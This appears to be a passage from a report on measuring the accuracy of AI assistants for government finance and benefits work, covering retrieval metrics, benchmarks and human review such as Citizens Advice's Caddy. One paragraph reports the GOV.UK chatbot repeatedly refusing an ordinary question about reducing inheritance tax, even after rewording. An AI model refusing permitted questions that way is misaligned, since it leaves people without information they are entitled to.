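Under a strict grading rule, the reply is wrong. An official who relied on it could refuse a legitimate claim for a van and pay for loan interest that the scheme doesn't cover.

Recall shows whether the three missing costs were lost in the search or in writing the reply. If each cost has its own sentence in the agreed answer and the retrieved passages contain only four of the seven, recall is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57, and the developers need to improve the search or the documents. If the passages contain all seven, recall is 1 and the model left the three out when it wrote the reply.

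Precision measures whether the search puts relevant passages first. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as an average of the precision at each rank, where precision at rank k is the share of the first k passages that are relevant. Only ranks with a relevant passage count towards the average. If the search returns four passages and the first and third are relevant, precision is 1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third, so the average is 0.83.

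The measures are more informative together. According to *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, documentation from the software company Red Hat, high correctness with low faithfulness indicates that the model is answering from its training data instead of the retrieved documents. A finance office should treat this as a warning even when the answers are right, because the training data won't include future rule changes.

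High faithfulness can be just as misleading. In the severance case, suppose the tool retrieves only the paragraph with the old limit and replies that the limit is £100,000 and that the accounting officer can approve the payment. The paragraph supports both claims, so faithfulness is 2 ÷ 2, a perfect score. The agreed answer contains three claims: some payments of any size need Treasury approval, a confidentiality clause alone makes this payment one of them, and the department must have approval before making an offer. Neither of the tool's claims matches any of these, so correctness is 0 ÷ (0 + 0.5 × 5) = 0. Recall is also zero, because the old paragraph supports none of the agreed answer's claims.

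This kind of error is easy to catch if the experts have recorded the source of each answer. Ragas' *Context Precision* describes a version of precision that ignores the text and compares the identification numbers of the retrieved documents with those of the correct ones. A grading model might rate the July and November guidance as equally relevant because much of their wording is the same. But the two versions have different numbers, so this check would show that the tool had used the old one. It needs no language model, so the office can run it on every question after every update to the document store.

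### KemenkeuGPT

One of the few published tests of an assistant for a finance ministry comes from Indonesia. In *KemenkeuGPT*, Febrian and Figueredo (2024) describe a prototype they built at the University of Nottingham with funding from the education endowment of Indonesia's finance ministry (abbreviated Kemenkeu in Indonesian). The tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, so its scores don't show what current tools can do. The study is still useful because they graded the tool in three ways and got very different results.

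Ministry staff already had a dashboard for financial data and a website for regulations, but finding anything the dashboard didn't show took a long time. Febrian and Figueredo collected documents and data from 2003 to 2023 from the ministry, the national statistics agency and the International Monetary Fund. The ministry also gave them a summary of monthly transactions since 2014, with about 180,000 records. The ministry refused their requests for more data, and a non-disclosure agreement kept them from analysing individual transactions.

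They first tried seven language models, each with two vector databases. Accuracy ranged from 4% to 35%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, at 31% with one database and 35% with the other.

Ministry staff answered a survey about the tool between March 21 and April 6, 2024. Their responses fell into five themes: they wanted the tool to know more, use language consistently, be more accurate, give sources and have a better interface. Staff were also asked to supply correct answers, with sources, where the tool's answers had been inadequate. This produced 100 questions and answers.

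The developers then made a series of changes, and ministry staff with expertise in public finance judged the answers.

| Stage | What changed | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original documents | 35% | 1.5 seconds |
| More documents | Over 1,000 documents from the ministry's website | 42% | 2.3 seconds |
| New prompts | Software that can turn answers into tables and charts, and an instruction to reply in the language of the question | 60% | 10.9 seconds |
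| Fine-tuning | Further training of the model on example questions and answers | 61% | 10.5 seconds |

The new prompts brought the largest gain, 18 percentage points, but also made the tool almost five times slower. Because the developers changed several things at this stage, it isn't clear which helped. Replies in the wrong language may have accounted for some of the earlier failures, since in the survey staff had complained about language. The developers collected nearly 3,000 examples from the ministry's website and the customs directorate for fine-tuning, but it added only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

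Febrian and Figueredo don't state how many questions they used to calculate any of these percentages, or whether they kept the 100 questions from staff out of the fine-tuning data. Those 100 are the obvious candidates for the test questions, but the first test seems to have come before the survey that produced them. If they were used, they may have been harder than average, because staff supplied them while reporting the tool's shortcomings.

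Febrian and Figueredo also don't specify how accurate the tool would need to be for staff to rely on it, though they acknowledge that the result is below 70%. They don't report how often staff could answer the same questions without the tool.

They also interviewed one expert from the ministry, who thought the tool could become essential for decision-making. The expert expected it to help customer service staff find accurate information quickly and to give the ministry's directors more specific answers than ChatGPT could. But at 61% accuracy, the staff would have received wrong answers to about four in ten questions.

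### Why one tool scored 61%, 64% and 44%

The 61% accuracy score comes from human graders. Grading by a language model gave 64%, and the Ragas correctness measure gave 44%.

The first two figures are close, but the two methods were far apart on the base model. People judged 35% of its answers correct, while the grading model passed 48%. The tool therefore improved by 26 percentage points under human grading but only 16 under model grading. A grader that passes many wrong answers would produce this difference, because it raises a weak tool's score more than a strong one's. If both methods covered the same questions, a grading model that passed 88% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones would have given both of the model-graded scores. This is only one possible explanation, because the study doesn't compare the grades answer by answer.

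The 44% is lower partly because it measures how far the claims in a reply overlap with those in the agreed answer, and it penalises every extra claim, including true ones. If an official asks for a deadline and the tool gives the right date and two other correct facts, a human grader would mark the reply as right, but its correctness score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.5.

The calculation may also have included text similarity. Ragas' *Answer Correctness* explains that the score is a weighted average of this overlap and the similarity between the two texts, and Ragas' *Metrics* gives default weights of 75% for overlap and 25% for similarity. Febrian and Figueredo print only the formula for the overlap, so it is unclear whether they used the default. If they did, and the average similarity was 0.8, the overlap alone would have been 0.32.

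KemenkeuGPT's other Ragas scores, 73% for faithfulness, 40% for precision and 60% for recall, help to show what went wrong. More than a quarter of its claims had no support in the retrieved passages, and the search missed about 40% of the content of the agreed answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo without the improvements scored 47%, 20% and 40% on the same measures, and 42% for correctness, two points lower than KemenkeuGPT. The changes made the replies much more faithful to the retrieved text but barely raised their correctness score.

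These figures may come from a very small test. The precision and recall scores of all eight models are exact multiples of 10%, and seven of the eight have a recall of exactly 40%. That would be surprising with 100 questions but not with about ten. The precision scores are also hard to compare with other tools' scores, because the paper's formula divides by the number of retrieved passages rather than the number of relevant ones. In the earlier example with four passages, that would reduce precision from 0.83 to 0.42.

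An office that wants a single figure for its decision should use the share of answers that the experts judged right under a written rule, and report the number of questions with it. The Ragas scores are more useful to developers. KemenkeuGPT's low recall, for example, suggests repairing the search first. In *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025) tested several such repairs on company reports. The largest gains came from adding information about each passage, such as its topic and the organisations it mentions, before turning it into a vector.

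Febrian and Figueredo expected user feedback to improve KemenkeuGPT, but they appear to have published no later test of it. The ministry's Directorate General of Treasury has since developed its own assistant, TreasurAI, with no stated connection to KemenkeuGPT. TreasurAI turns staff questions into database queries and also searches documents. It was still a prototype in May 2025, according to the directorate's presentation *AI in Treasury Operations* (2025), and the next phase would improve its accuracy and build it into decision-support systems.

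A decree that the directorate issued the following month (Direktorat Jenderal Perbendaharaan, 2025) requires TreasurAI, among other conditions, to convert questions into queries with a "high level" of accuracy. The decree gives no figure and describes no test, so it is unclear from the decree whether a result such as 61% would be acceptable.

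## How accurate current tools are on government rules and figures

In late 2026, the best tool in one test found the right figure in scanned US Treasury accounts about 65% of the time. In another test, the best model covered 77% of the points experts wanted in answers about American food assistance. The British government reports 90% accuracy for its public chatbot. These percentages measure different things, so an office can't use any of them to predict how its own assistant will perform. Most of the tests use the public's questions or published documents, and very few measure how well an assistant answers staff from internal guidance.

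### Food assistance rules in the United States

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is the most detailed recent test of answers about government rules. It covers SNAP, which the federal government funds and the states run, so many rules differ by state. Its 459 scenarios cover all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. The questions come from people who receive or want SNAP, not from caseworkers.

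Each scenario has an opening question and some background facts. In one, the client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and gives details such as the size of the bonus only later in the conversation. GPT-5.5 plays the client. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the answers against a list of required points validated by SNAP policy experts. Each scenario has between six and seven required points on average. Published scores come from a random subset of 230 scenarios.

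On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led, covering 76.93% of the required points. The share of fully correct answers could be much lower, because an answer that covers five of six points earns most of the credit even if the missing point decides whether a family qualifies. If a model had an independent 77% chance of covering each of six points, only about 21% of its answers would cover all six. Missed points probably cluster in the harder scenarios, so the real share is likely to be higher, but the difference can't be calculated from the published score.

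The grading also adds some error. Claude Opus 4.7's grades matched the experts' on 80.6% of 124 points. It failed 15 points that the experts had passed and passed 7 that they had failed, so the published scores may be a few points too low.

In June 2026 Vals AI ran 12 models under four conditions, with these average scores:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
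| Conversation with the client | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation alone added 24.5 percentage points and web search alone added 4.5. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly worse with search than without it.

The models' follow-up questions probably explain only part of the 24.5-point gain, although Vals AI credits the gain to them and compares them to a good caseworker interview. In the sample conversation on its website, the model's first reply is a long answer that asks the client nothing. The simulated client then asks five more questions, including one about the notice period, which the client's briefing had listed as something to mention. A real person who was satisfied with the first reply wouldn't have asked. Follow-up questions are still worth building into an assistant.

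A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. In the current rankings, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, six points below Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. An office should therefore repeat its own test before it changes models. The top-ranked model took about 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.29% and took just over three minutes, which is closer to what an official might tolerate.

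### Which failures a better model can fix

The SNAP experts found three patterns in the models' failures: local procedures, recent rule changes and rules that interact.

Models did poorly when the answer depended on what a particular state, county or office does, such as how it reschedules a missed interview. In the sample conversation, the client asks how long unspent benefits stay on a card in Missouri. Federal rules let each state remove benefits either after 274 days without account activity or 274 days after it paid them, even if the person has used the card since. Missouri uses the second method. The model found both options but couldn't establish which one applied, and a better model couldn't have either, because the state's policy memos are behind a password. Its reply explained this, advised the client to assume the stricter rule, and gave a phone number.

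Models had more trouble with recent rule changes when people had written little about them. They did relatively well on new exceptions to SNAP's work requirements, which had been widely discussed, but worse on changes to immigrants' eligibility under the same 2025 law, HR1. Fees can also go out of date. Broome (2026), in *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, relays an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade in which Google's AI summary gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. The department contrasted this with the company registration fees in force since February 1, 2026, which were £124 by post and £100 online. A more capable model may search better, but it still needs a current source.

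Accuracy also fell when several rules applied at once, for example when the answer depended on who counts as part of the household, which deductions apply to their income and where the state sets its limit. Better models should help most with these questions, especially if ordinary software does the calculation. *Law And Order* (2026) tested a method in which a language model turns tax rules into code, which then calculates the tax return. On returns for the 2025 tax year, one of seven models scored 100% and another scored 0%, so the choice of model still mattered a great deal. Tax forms suit this method because they define each step. Many finance rules depend on words such as "reasonable", which are much harder to put into code.

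The top SNAP score rose from 68.1% in June to 76.93% in October, but Vals AI hasn't updated its analysis of the failures, so it isn't clear which of the three patterns improved. A finance office has an advantage on local procedure because it can add its own manuals, which the public can't see, to the document store. But a model is unlikely to have learned much about those manuals in training, so it has little other knowledge to use when the search fails. The SNAP test didn't measure how models perform with official internal documents. Vals AI lists that as a subject for future research.

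An office can't conclude much from the scores for individual topics. The lowest, 41.2% for benefit denials, is based on three questions, and the highest, 86.1% for certification periods (how long a household's approval lasts), is based on two. The four topics with at least 20 questions all have scores between 54.8% and 60.3%.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for the public, and it answers only from guidance on the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which develops it, uses six criteria:

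| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | The reply strictly follows the retrieved guidance |
| Relevance and answer rate | The reply addresses the question, and the tool handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | GOV.UK supports every fact in the reply |
| Factual completeness | The reply includes all necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
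| Reputational safety | The tool avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content |

Groundedness is close to faithfulness.

According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy across all topics rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers and count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. This rule is stricter than the SNAP test's, which gives partial credit for partial answers. Many of the answers GOV.UK Chat's assessors count as inaccurate cover only part of the question. Some of these are deliberate, because the developers decided that the tool should offer the most relevant guidance available when GOV.UK doesn't have a complete answer.

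The tool answers 88% of in-scope questions. In the first pilot, it sometimes failed to answer because of a question's wording, so the developers had it ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to questions it answers, out of 100 in-scope questions it answers about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered.

These results have the advantage of coming from real users' questions. The two pilots collected more than 26,000 questions from over 10,000 people, and the team reviewed 1,084 answers from the first and answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the second. GDS doesn't say which answers produced the 90% figure, or whether the 76% came from comparable questions, so some of the improvement may reflect a different test. It also gives no separate figure for tax or benefits. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service,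 2026) reports that performance stayed at the pilot's level over the first 15,000 questions after a quiet release in March.

Two outside organisations have tested the GOV.UK chatbot on tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for taxpayers who can't afford advice, asked it common questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises its answer on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the group asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot answered that no capital gains tax would be due. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

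Another question left out a fact the chatbot needed. LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy. The chatbot answered "No", which is right only if the person's total income is no more than £35,000. It then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader might have stopped at the first sentence. LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was probably below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was small.

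The consumer organisation Which? got a good answer from the chatbot about new digital reporting rules for the self-employed and landlords. An answer on rental income gave the main thresholds correctly but didn't explain that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. The chatbot also refused several times to say how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the writer reworded the question, apparently because it treated this as a request for advice. If the developers class such questions as out of scope, these refusals don't lower the 88% answer rate. An office that compares answer rates therefore needs to know what each developer counts as in scope.

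### Answers without any documents

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models answer questions about British public services from their training data alone, as a general chatbot may do. A language model wrote 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating how people ask questions on internet forums. Three people checked a sample of 100.

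The scoring is close to the Ragas correctness measure, and 1 is a perfect score. The models' averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but scores varied widely from question to question. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the average down. Most models declined to answer less than 1% of the time, and the highest rate was 1.4%.

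The scores may also be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the highest average, made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers contained. For it to average 0.87, the grader, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, must have judged that the much shorter reference answers supported at least 77% of all the model's claims. The researchers report that the grader agreed well with human judgement on a sample, but it may still have accepted true or plausible claims that the reference answers didn't contain.

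The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation that took part in the research, describes some of the bad answers, including two from the model Qwen3-32B. One wrongly listed a maternity grant as available in Scotland. The other gave a small charity the standard deadline for personal tax returns without first establishing the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. Newer models have replaced most of those in the test, so the averages are already dated. The low refusal rates are a better reason for caution than the averages, because users get no warning when a model lacks the correct information.

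### Figures in financial documents

The hardest recent tests require exact figures from old government accounts. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) has 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes that the US Treasury published between 1793 and 2024. The tool has to find the right volume, read the page and reply with one number. A short program, not a language model, checks whether the number falls within a narrow range. The researchers work for Veris AI, which makes the simulated file store they used.

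Ten agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using tools, each had three attempts at every question. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 64.8% of attempts correct, but it got only 45.7% of the questions right all three times. The weakest agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, got 16.7% of attempts correct.

An office might still prefer the second-placed agent, Gemini 4 Argon, because it gave fewer wrong numbers, about 12 in every 100 attempts compared with about 29 for Opus 5.5. It got 60% of attempts right but often ran out of time without giving a number. An official can look up a missing figure elsewhere, but may put a wrong one straight into a briefing.

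Misread digits were the most common cause of failure. In a 1945 table of unemployment funds, a faint 8 looks like a 6. Of 30 attempts at a question about the table, 16 gave $6,679,296,407.45, which is $2,000 too low. Subtracting withdrawals from receipts on the same page would have given the correct balance. Misread digits affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones.

Repeating a question, or putting it to a different model, was a poor way to catch errors. In 72 cases an agent gave the same wrong number three times, and 62% of wrong numbers also came from at least one other agent. Checking figures against the table's totals helped when agents acted on the result, but in 30 failed replies the agent reported the printed figure even though its own check had pointed to the right one. An office that needs figures from scanned tables could use ordinary software to compare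 each figure with the table's totals and send any mismatch to a person.

Tambi and colleagues chose figures they could confirm from a table's totals. This favoured faint, hard-to-read ones, so 64.8% probably understates performance on ordinary pages. The researchers also didn't measure how well people answer the same questions.

The data software company Databricks has published a test, *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026), with 133 questions about 89,000 pages of Treasury bulletins. Leading models answered under 5% of the questions correctly from memory and under 12% with web access, so they depended on having the documents. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 50% on the test, according to OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026).

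Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a newer set of 90 questions drawn from the accounts that Tambi and colleagues used. Five models averaged 26.0% in their makers' standard software. The same models averaged 24 points higher in Genie, a Databricks product that works from a version of the documents already converted to text. The best Genie result was 60%, and the winner of a competition for university teams scored 63.3%. The comparison suggests that preparing the documents can matter as much as choosing the model, though Databricks has a commercial interest in it. The questions are harder than most that staff would ask. They need evidence from almost seven documents on average, and one calls for a statistical trend in Medicare spending.

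Results are better on company reports. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) reports scores between 75% and 78% on three established question sets. When the model wrote a small program for each calculation instead of doing the sum itself, arithmetic errors fell by 88%. The largest remaining problem was taking the wrong number from the document.

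Some published percentages don't measure accuracy. *Rethinking Retrieval* (Lumer, Melich and colleagues, 2025) reports a 68% "win rate" for one search method on company filings, which means that a language model rated that method's answers better than a rival method's in 68% of comparisons. In any one comparison, both answers could have been right or both wrong.

### Tests of staff tools

The table shows whose questions each main test represents. The Treasury tests are closest to finance work, but they cover historical figures rather than the rules officials apply.

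| Test | Who asks | What the tool can use | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI on SNAP | The public (simulated) | The web | Required points covered | 76.93% |
| Government Digital Service on GOV.UK Chat | The public | GOV.UK guidance | Answers that meet the full standard | 90% |
| Majithia and colleagues on public services | The public (simulated) | Training data only | Overlap with a reference answer | 0.87 out of 1 |
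| Tambi and colleagues on Treasury accounts | Analysts (simulated) | Scanned public accounts | Attempts with the right figure | 64.8% |
| Databricks on Treasury accounts | Analysts (simulated) | Public accounts and some web sources | Exact answers | 63.3% |

There are few published tests of assistants that use internal finance guidance to answer staff questions. KemenkeuGPT's 61% is one of the few results from a finance ministry, and it comes from an old model. The best evidence on how staff use such answers is an experiment with American benefits caseworkers, which the next section describes.

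Other parts of government have published little as well. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers a tool that searches policy documents and writes answers. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reported that nobody checks the quality of the text this tool generates. Without such checks, the department has no evidence of whether the answers are good or poor.

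General rankings of models can't fill this gap. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on German-language public administration tasks, including question answering, and no model came first on everything. It also cites a review by Rystrøm and colleagues, which found that no existing benchmark meets the public sector's requirements.

An office also cannot assume that its staff would answer every question correctly without a tool. For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, auditors phoned the tax agency 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions. Agents answered accurately 17% of the time on individual tax, 56% on benefits and 54% on business tax. Only about a third of the answers on benefits and business tax were complete. The agency's scripted chatbot was right about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today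 (2025).

Those agents were answering the public by phone, so their results are little evidence of how well finance officials do when they have time to look up a rule. To find out how its own staff compare with an assistant, an office has to give both the same test questions and grade the answers by the same standard.

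## Human review: what staff catch and how to organise the check

Testing an assistant and staff separately on the same questions doesn't show how well they do together. An official normally reads the assistant's answer before using it, so the number of errors that get through depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that human review stops before anyone uses them. Finance offices have published no catch rates for their assistants, so the best evidence comes from benefits casework.

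### An experiment with caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They had about four years' experience on average. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. Of the 125, 31 chosen at random worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question.

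The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, using answers from two OpenAI models. SNAP experts helped them pick the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where the models had made a mistake, the most plausible wrong one. The researchers could then set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%. The results are therefore still useful now that better models have replaced those two.

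| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% correct) | 17 | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% correct) | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers who guessed would have scored 20% to 25%. Better suggestions from the chatbot helped them, but they began to score lower than the chatbot once it was right about 80% of the time. In the high-quality group, at least 43 of the 45 suggestions were correct, yet caseworkers got only about 34 questions right.

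The suggestions made almost no difference to speed. The typical time per question was 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The averages combine over-reliance, which is accepting wrong suggestions, with under-reliance, which is rejecting right ones. To separate them, Gosciak and colleagues took the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion and compared how often caseworkers answered correctly after seeing a wrong suggestion, a right one or none.

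| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium (11) | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard (20) | 13% | 22% | 68% |
| All (35) | 18.5% | 38% | 73% |

Over-reliance was clearest on the easy questions. Three-quarters of the unaided answers were right, but only 30% were right when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Many caseworkers apparently gave up an answer they would have reached on their own. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four easy questions, but the drop is a reason to doubt that staff will notice errors on subjects they know well.

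Under-reliance is clearest on the hard questions. Unaided caseworkers got only 22% of these questions right, but caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion still chose a different answer about a third of the time.

The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a poor one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and poor chatbots. Those who had agreed with the chatbot more often earlier in the test were more likely to agree with it again. A finance office therefore can't rely on staff to notice if an update makes the tool worse.

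For payments and refusals, over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) is a greater danger than under-reliance (rejecting right ones). A finance official who distrusts a right answer can look up the rule or ask a colleague, and will often reach the same answer an hour later, but one who accepts a wrong spending limit has no reason to keep looking. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that under-reliance is the larger problem as chatbots improve, but this follows from their test, in which anyone who rejected the right suggestion had to choose a wrong option.

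The experiment has other limits as a guide to finance work. The researchers asked caseworkers not to use outside sources, so it measured what they could catch from memory, without the rulebook. It also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than real ones, at least for software. A chatbot built for Los Angeles caseworkers by Nava, a company that worked on the study, got 85% of one set of questions right as multiple choice but 76% when answering in its own words.

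The caseworkers also cover many benefit programmes, and said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. A finance official who handles one set of rules might catch more errors. But 37% of the caseworkers failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions closely, and busy officials may read no more carefully.

A single test can't show how people behave after months of use. Nava's 14-week pilot, described in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, is better evidence of that. Even so, the next section uses the test's figures for right and wrong suggestions to calculate how accurate a tool must be before it helps more than it harms.

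### Asking staff to open the source

The simplest form of review is to give staff a link to the source and require them to check the answer against it, as the Treasury does with HERMeS. This needs no extra staff, but it only works if people open the link and read the source.

Studies of the public suggest that most people don't open the sources a chatbot links to. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. When its answers came with links, participants opened at least one 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found similar behaviour among 12 students who tried nine chatbots. Their click rate was highest in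 ChatGPT, at about 12%, yet they were satisfied with most of the answers.

These people had little to lose from a wrong answer, and an official who signs off payments may be more careful. But an office should use the tool's logs to see whether staff check answers, instead of asking them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, and most said they verified answers at least some of the time. People also check more when someone is watching. In a smaller study before the 308-person experiment, 16 people worked through questions with a researcher on a video call, and their rate of opening sources was 64%.

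Links improve accuracy slightly. In the 308-person experiment, when the assistant gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants reached the right answer 32% of the time with links and 22% without. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, the figures were 23% and 17%. Adding a fluent explanation therefore offset most of the benefit of the links.

Participants who opened a link after a wrong answer were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. Some of this gap may exist because careful people open more links. Participants who opened a source were still wrong 63% of the time, although the sources were generally accurate and there were only two possible answers.

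Citations can also mislead. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) gives an example from the AI tool of Westlaw, a legal research service, which was given a question about recovering overpaid food assistance in Alaska. The tool's answer was that the state could deduct the money from unemployment benefits, and it cited four provisions, none of which authorised this deduction. The citations might reassure an official, who would have to read all four to find the mistake.

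An office can make the check easier by showing the relevant paragraph above the assistant's explanation, along with the paragraph's start date and any end date. The official then has to confirm that the paragraph supports the answer and is in force. In the severance case, an end date beside the £100,000 limit would probably have prevented the offer. The answer also needs to suit its reader. dxw found that the authoritative style its expert users wanted was hard for generalists to understand quickly, so a later version used different voices for different parts of an answer.

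Displaying the model's confidence is a poor substitute for a source. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three such displays on 192 people answering difficult medical questions. Highlighting individual words where the model's confidence was low made people agree with it more. Showing the uncertainty of each step in its reasoning made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved their accuracy. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer.

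### Caddy: a supervisor approves each answer

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, has tried a stricter arrangement. Its advisers help the public with benefits, debt, housing and tax. One of its groups in Greater Manchester developed an assistant called Caddy with i.AI, the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence.

An adviser helping a client types a question into Caddy. The tool searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments, and approves or rejects it. According to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, advisers see only approved answers. If the supervisor rejects a draft, the adviser receives the comments instead.

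Unlike source-checking, this keeps rejected drafts from the adviser, so those drafts can't mislead them about things they already know, as the wrong suggestions did in the caseworker experiment. The supervisor still reads the drafts and may be misled in the same way.

i.AI's page *Caddy* reports initial results from a randomised trial. Supervisors passed 80% of the answers without revision, and an answer took about four minutes to generate, check and return. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* gives the earlier response time as ten minutes. The trial covered more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Compared with a control group, advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely to say they were confident in their advice and one and a half times as likely to say they had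 resolved the client's problem.

i.AI appears never to have published a full report of the trial. The summaries don't state how many advisers took part or whether anyone independently checked the approved answers. The results for confidence and resolved problems are the advisers' own opinions. Given how poorly the Los Angeles caseworkers judged their chatbot, greater confidence is weak evidence of better advice.

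The 80% figure is an approval rate, although Stanford Law School treats it as the share of correct answers. In an invented example, two offices each review 100 answers, and supervisors in both approve 80 and reject 20 that are wrong.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 78 | 22 | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Office B | 70 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 67% |

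Both offices would report 80% approval, but Office B's advisers would receive five times as many wrong answers. The difference would show only if an expert graded a sample of the approved answers without knowing what the supervisor decided.

The pilot also showed why supervisors rejected answers. Caddy could search only two websites, which didn't cover some specialised benefit and debt questions, and it handled vague questions badly. Developers can fix these faults, so the review was useful beyond stopping individual answers.

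Supervisors became a bottleneck, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers on their own. At a meeting described in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), someone asked whether the supervisor step was unnecessary and the money better spent on training. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the step "a crucial safeguard", but said there were plans to automate responses that were consistently correct. A later i.AI page, *Building better frontline services*, reports that more than 40 local offices use Caddy and that the tool sends answers for human checks "when needed", which suggests that supervisors no longer check every answer.

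### What it costs to review every answer

If a finance office handles 500 answers a week and a supervisor spends four minutes on each, checking takes about 33 hours a week, close to one full-time job. Caddy's four minutes includes the time to generate and deliver the answer, so its supervisors may spend less. Checking an exception in a long finance manual could easily take more.

The total also leaves out the time staff spend waiting. A supervisor with 33 hours of reviews in a 37-hour week is busy 90% of the time, and questions don't arrive at even intervals. For one reviewer, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

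average wait = review time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

The average wait here is 4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 36 minutes. The formula assumes that questions arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. If two supervisors share the same queue, the average wait falls to about one minute, and each supervisor has more than half the week for other work. An office that wants quick answers should spread the reviewing among several people, even if one person could do it all.

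A reviewer with a long queue will be tempted to approve answers without reading them. The office should record how long reviewers take and, if many approvals take only a few seconds, treat those answers as unreviewed.

### Reviewing costly answers and sampling the rest

An office can instead give reviewers fewer answers and more time, by sending them only the classes of question marked "allowed with review".

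Some American states select SNAP cases for a second check before they pay. After a caseworker works out a household's benefit, an experienced colleague looks for mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state that chose cases using three simple rules and projected that these checks would reduce its payment error rate by about 25%. The reviewers looked only at income and took less than five minutes per case, compared with about seven and a half minutes when the state timed broader checks.

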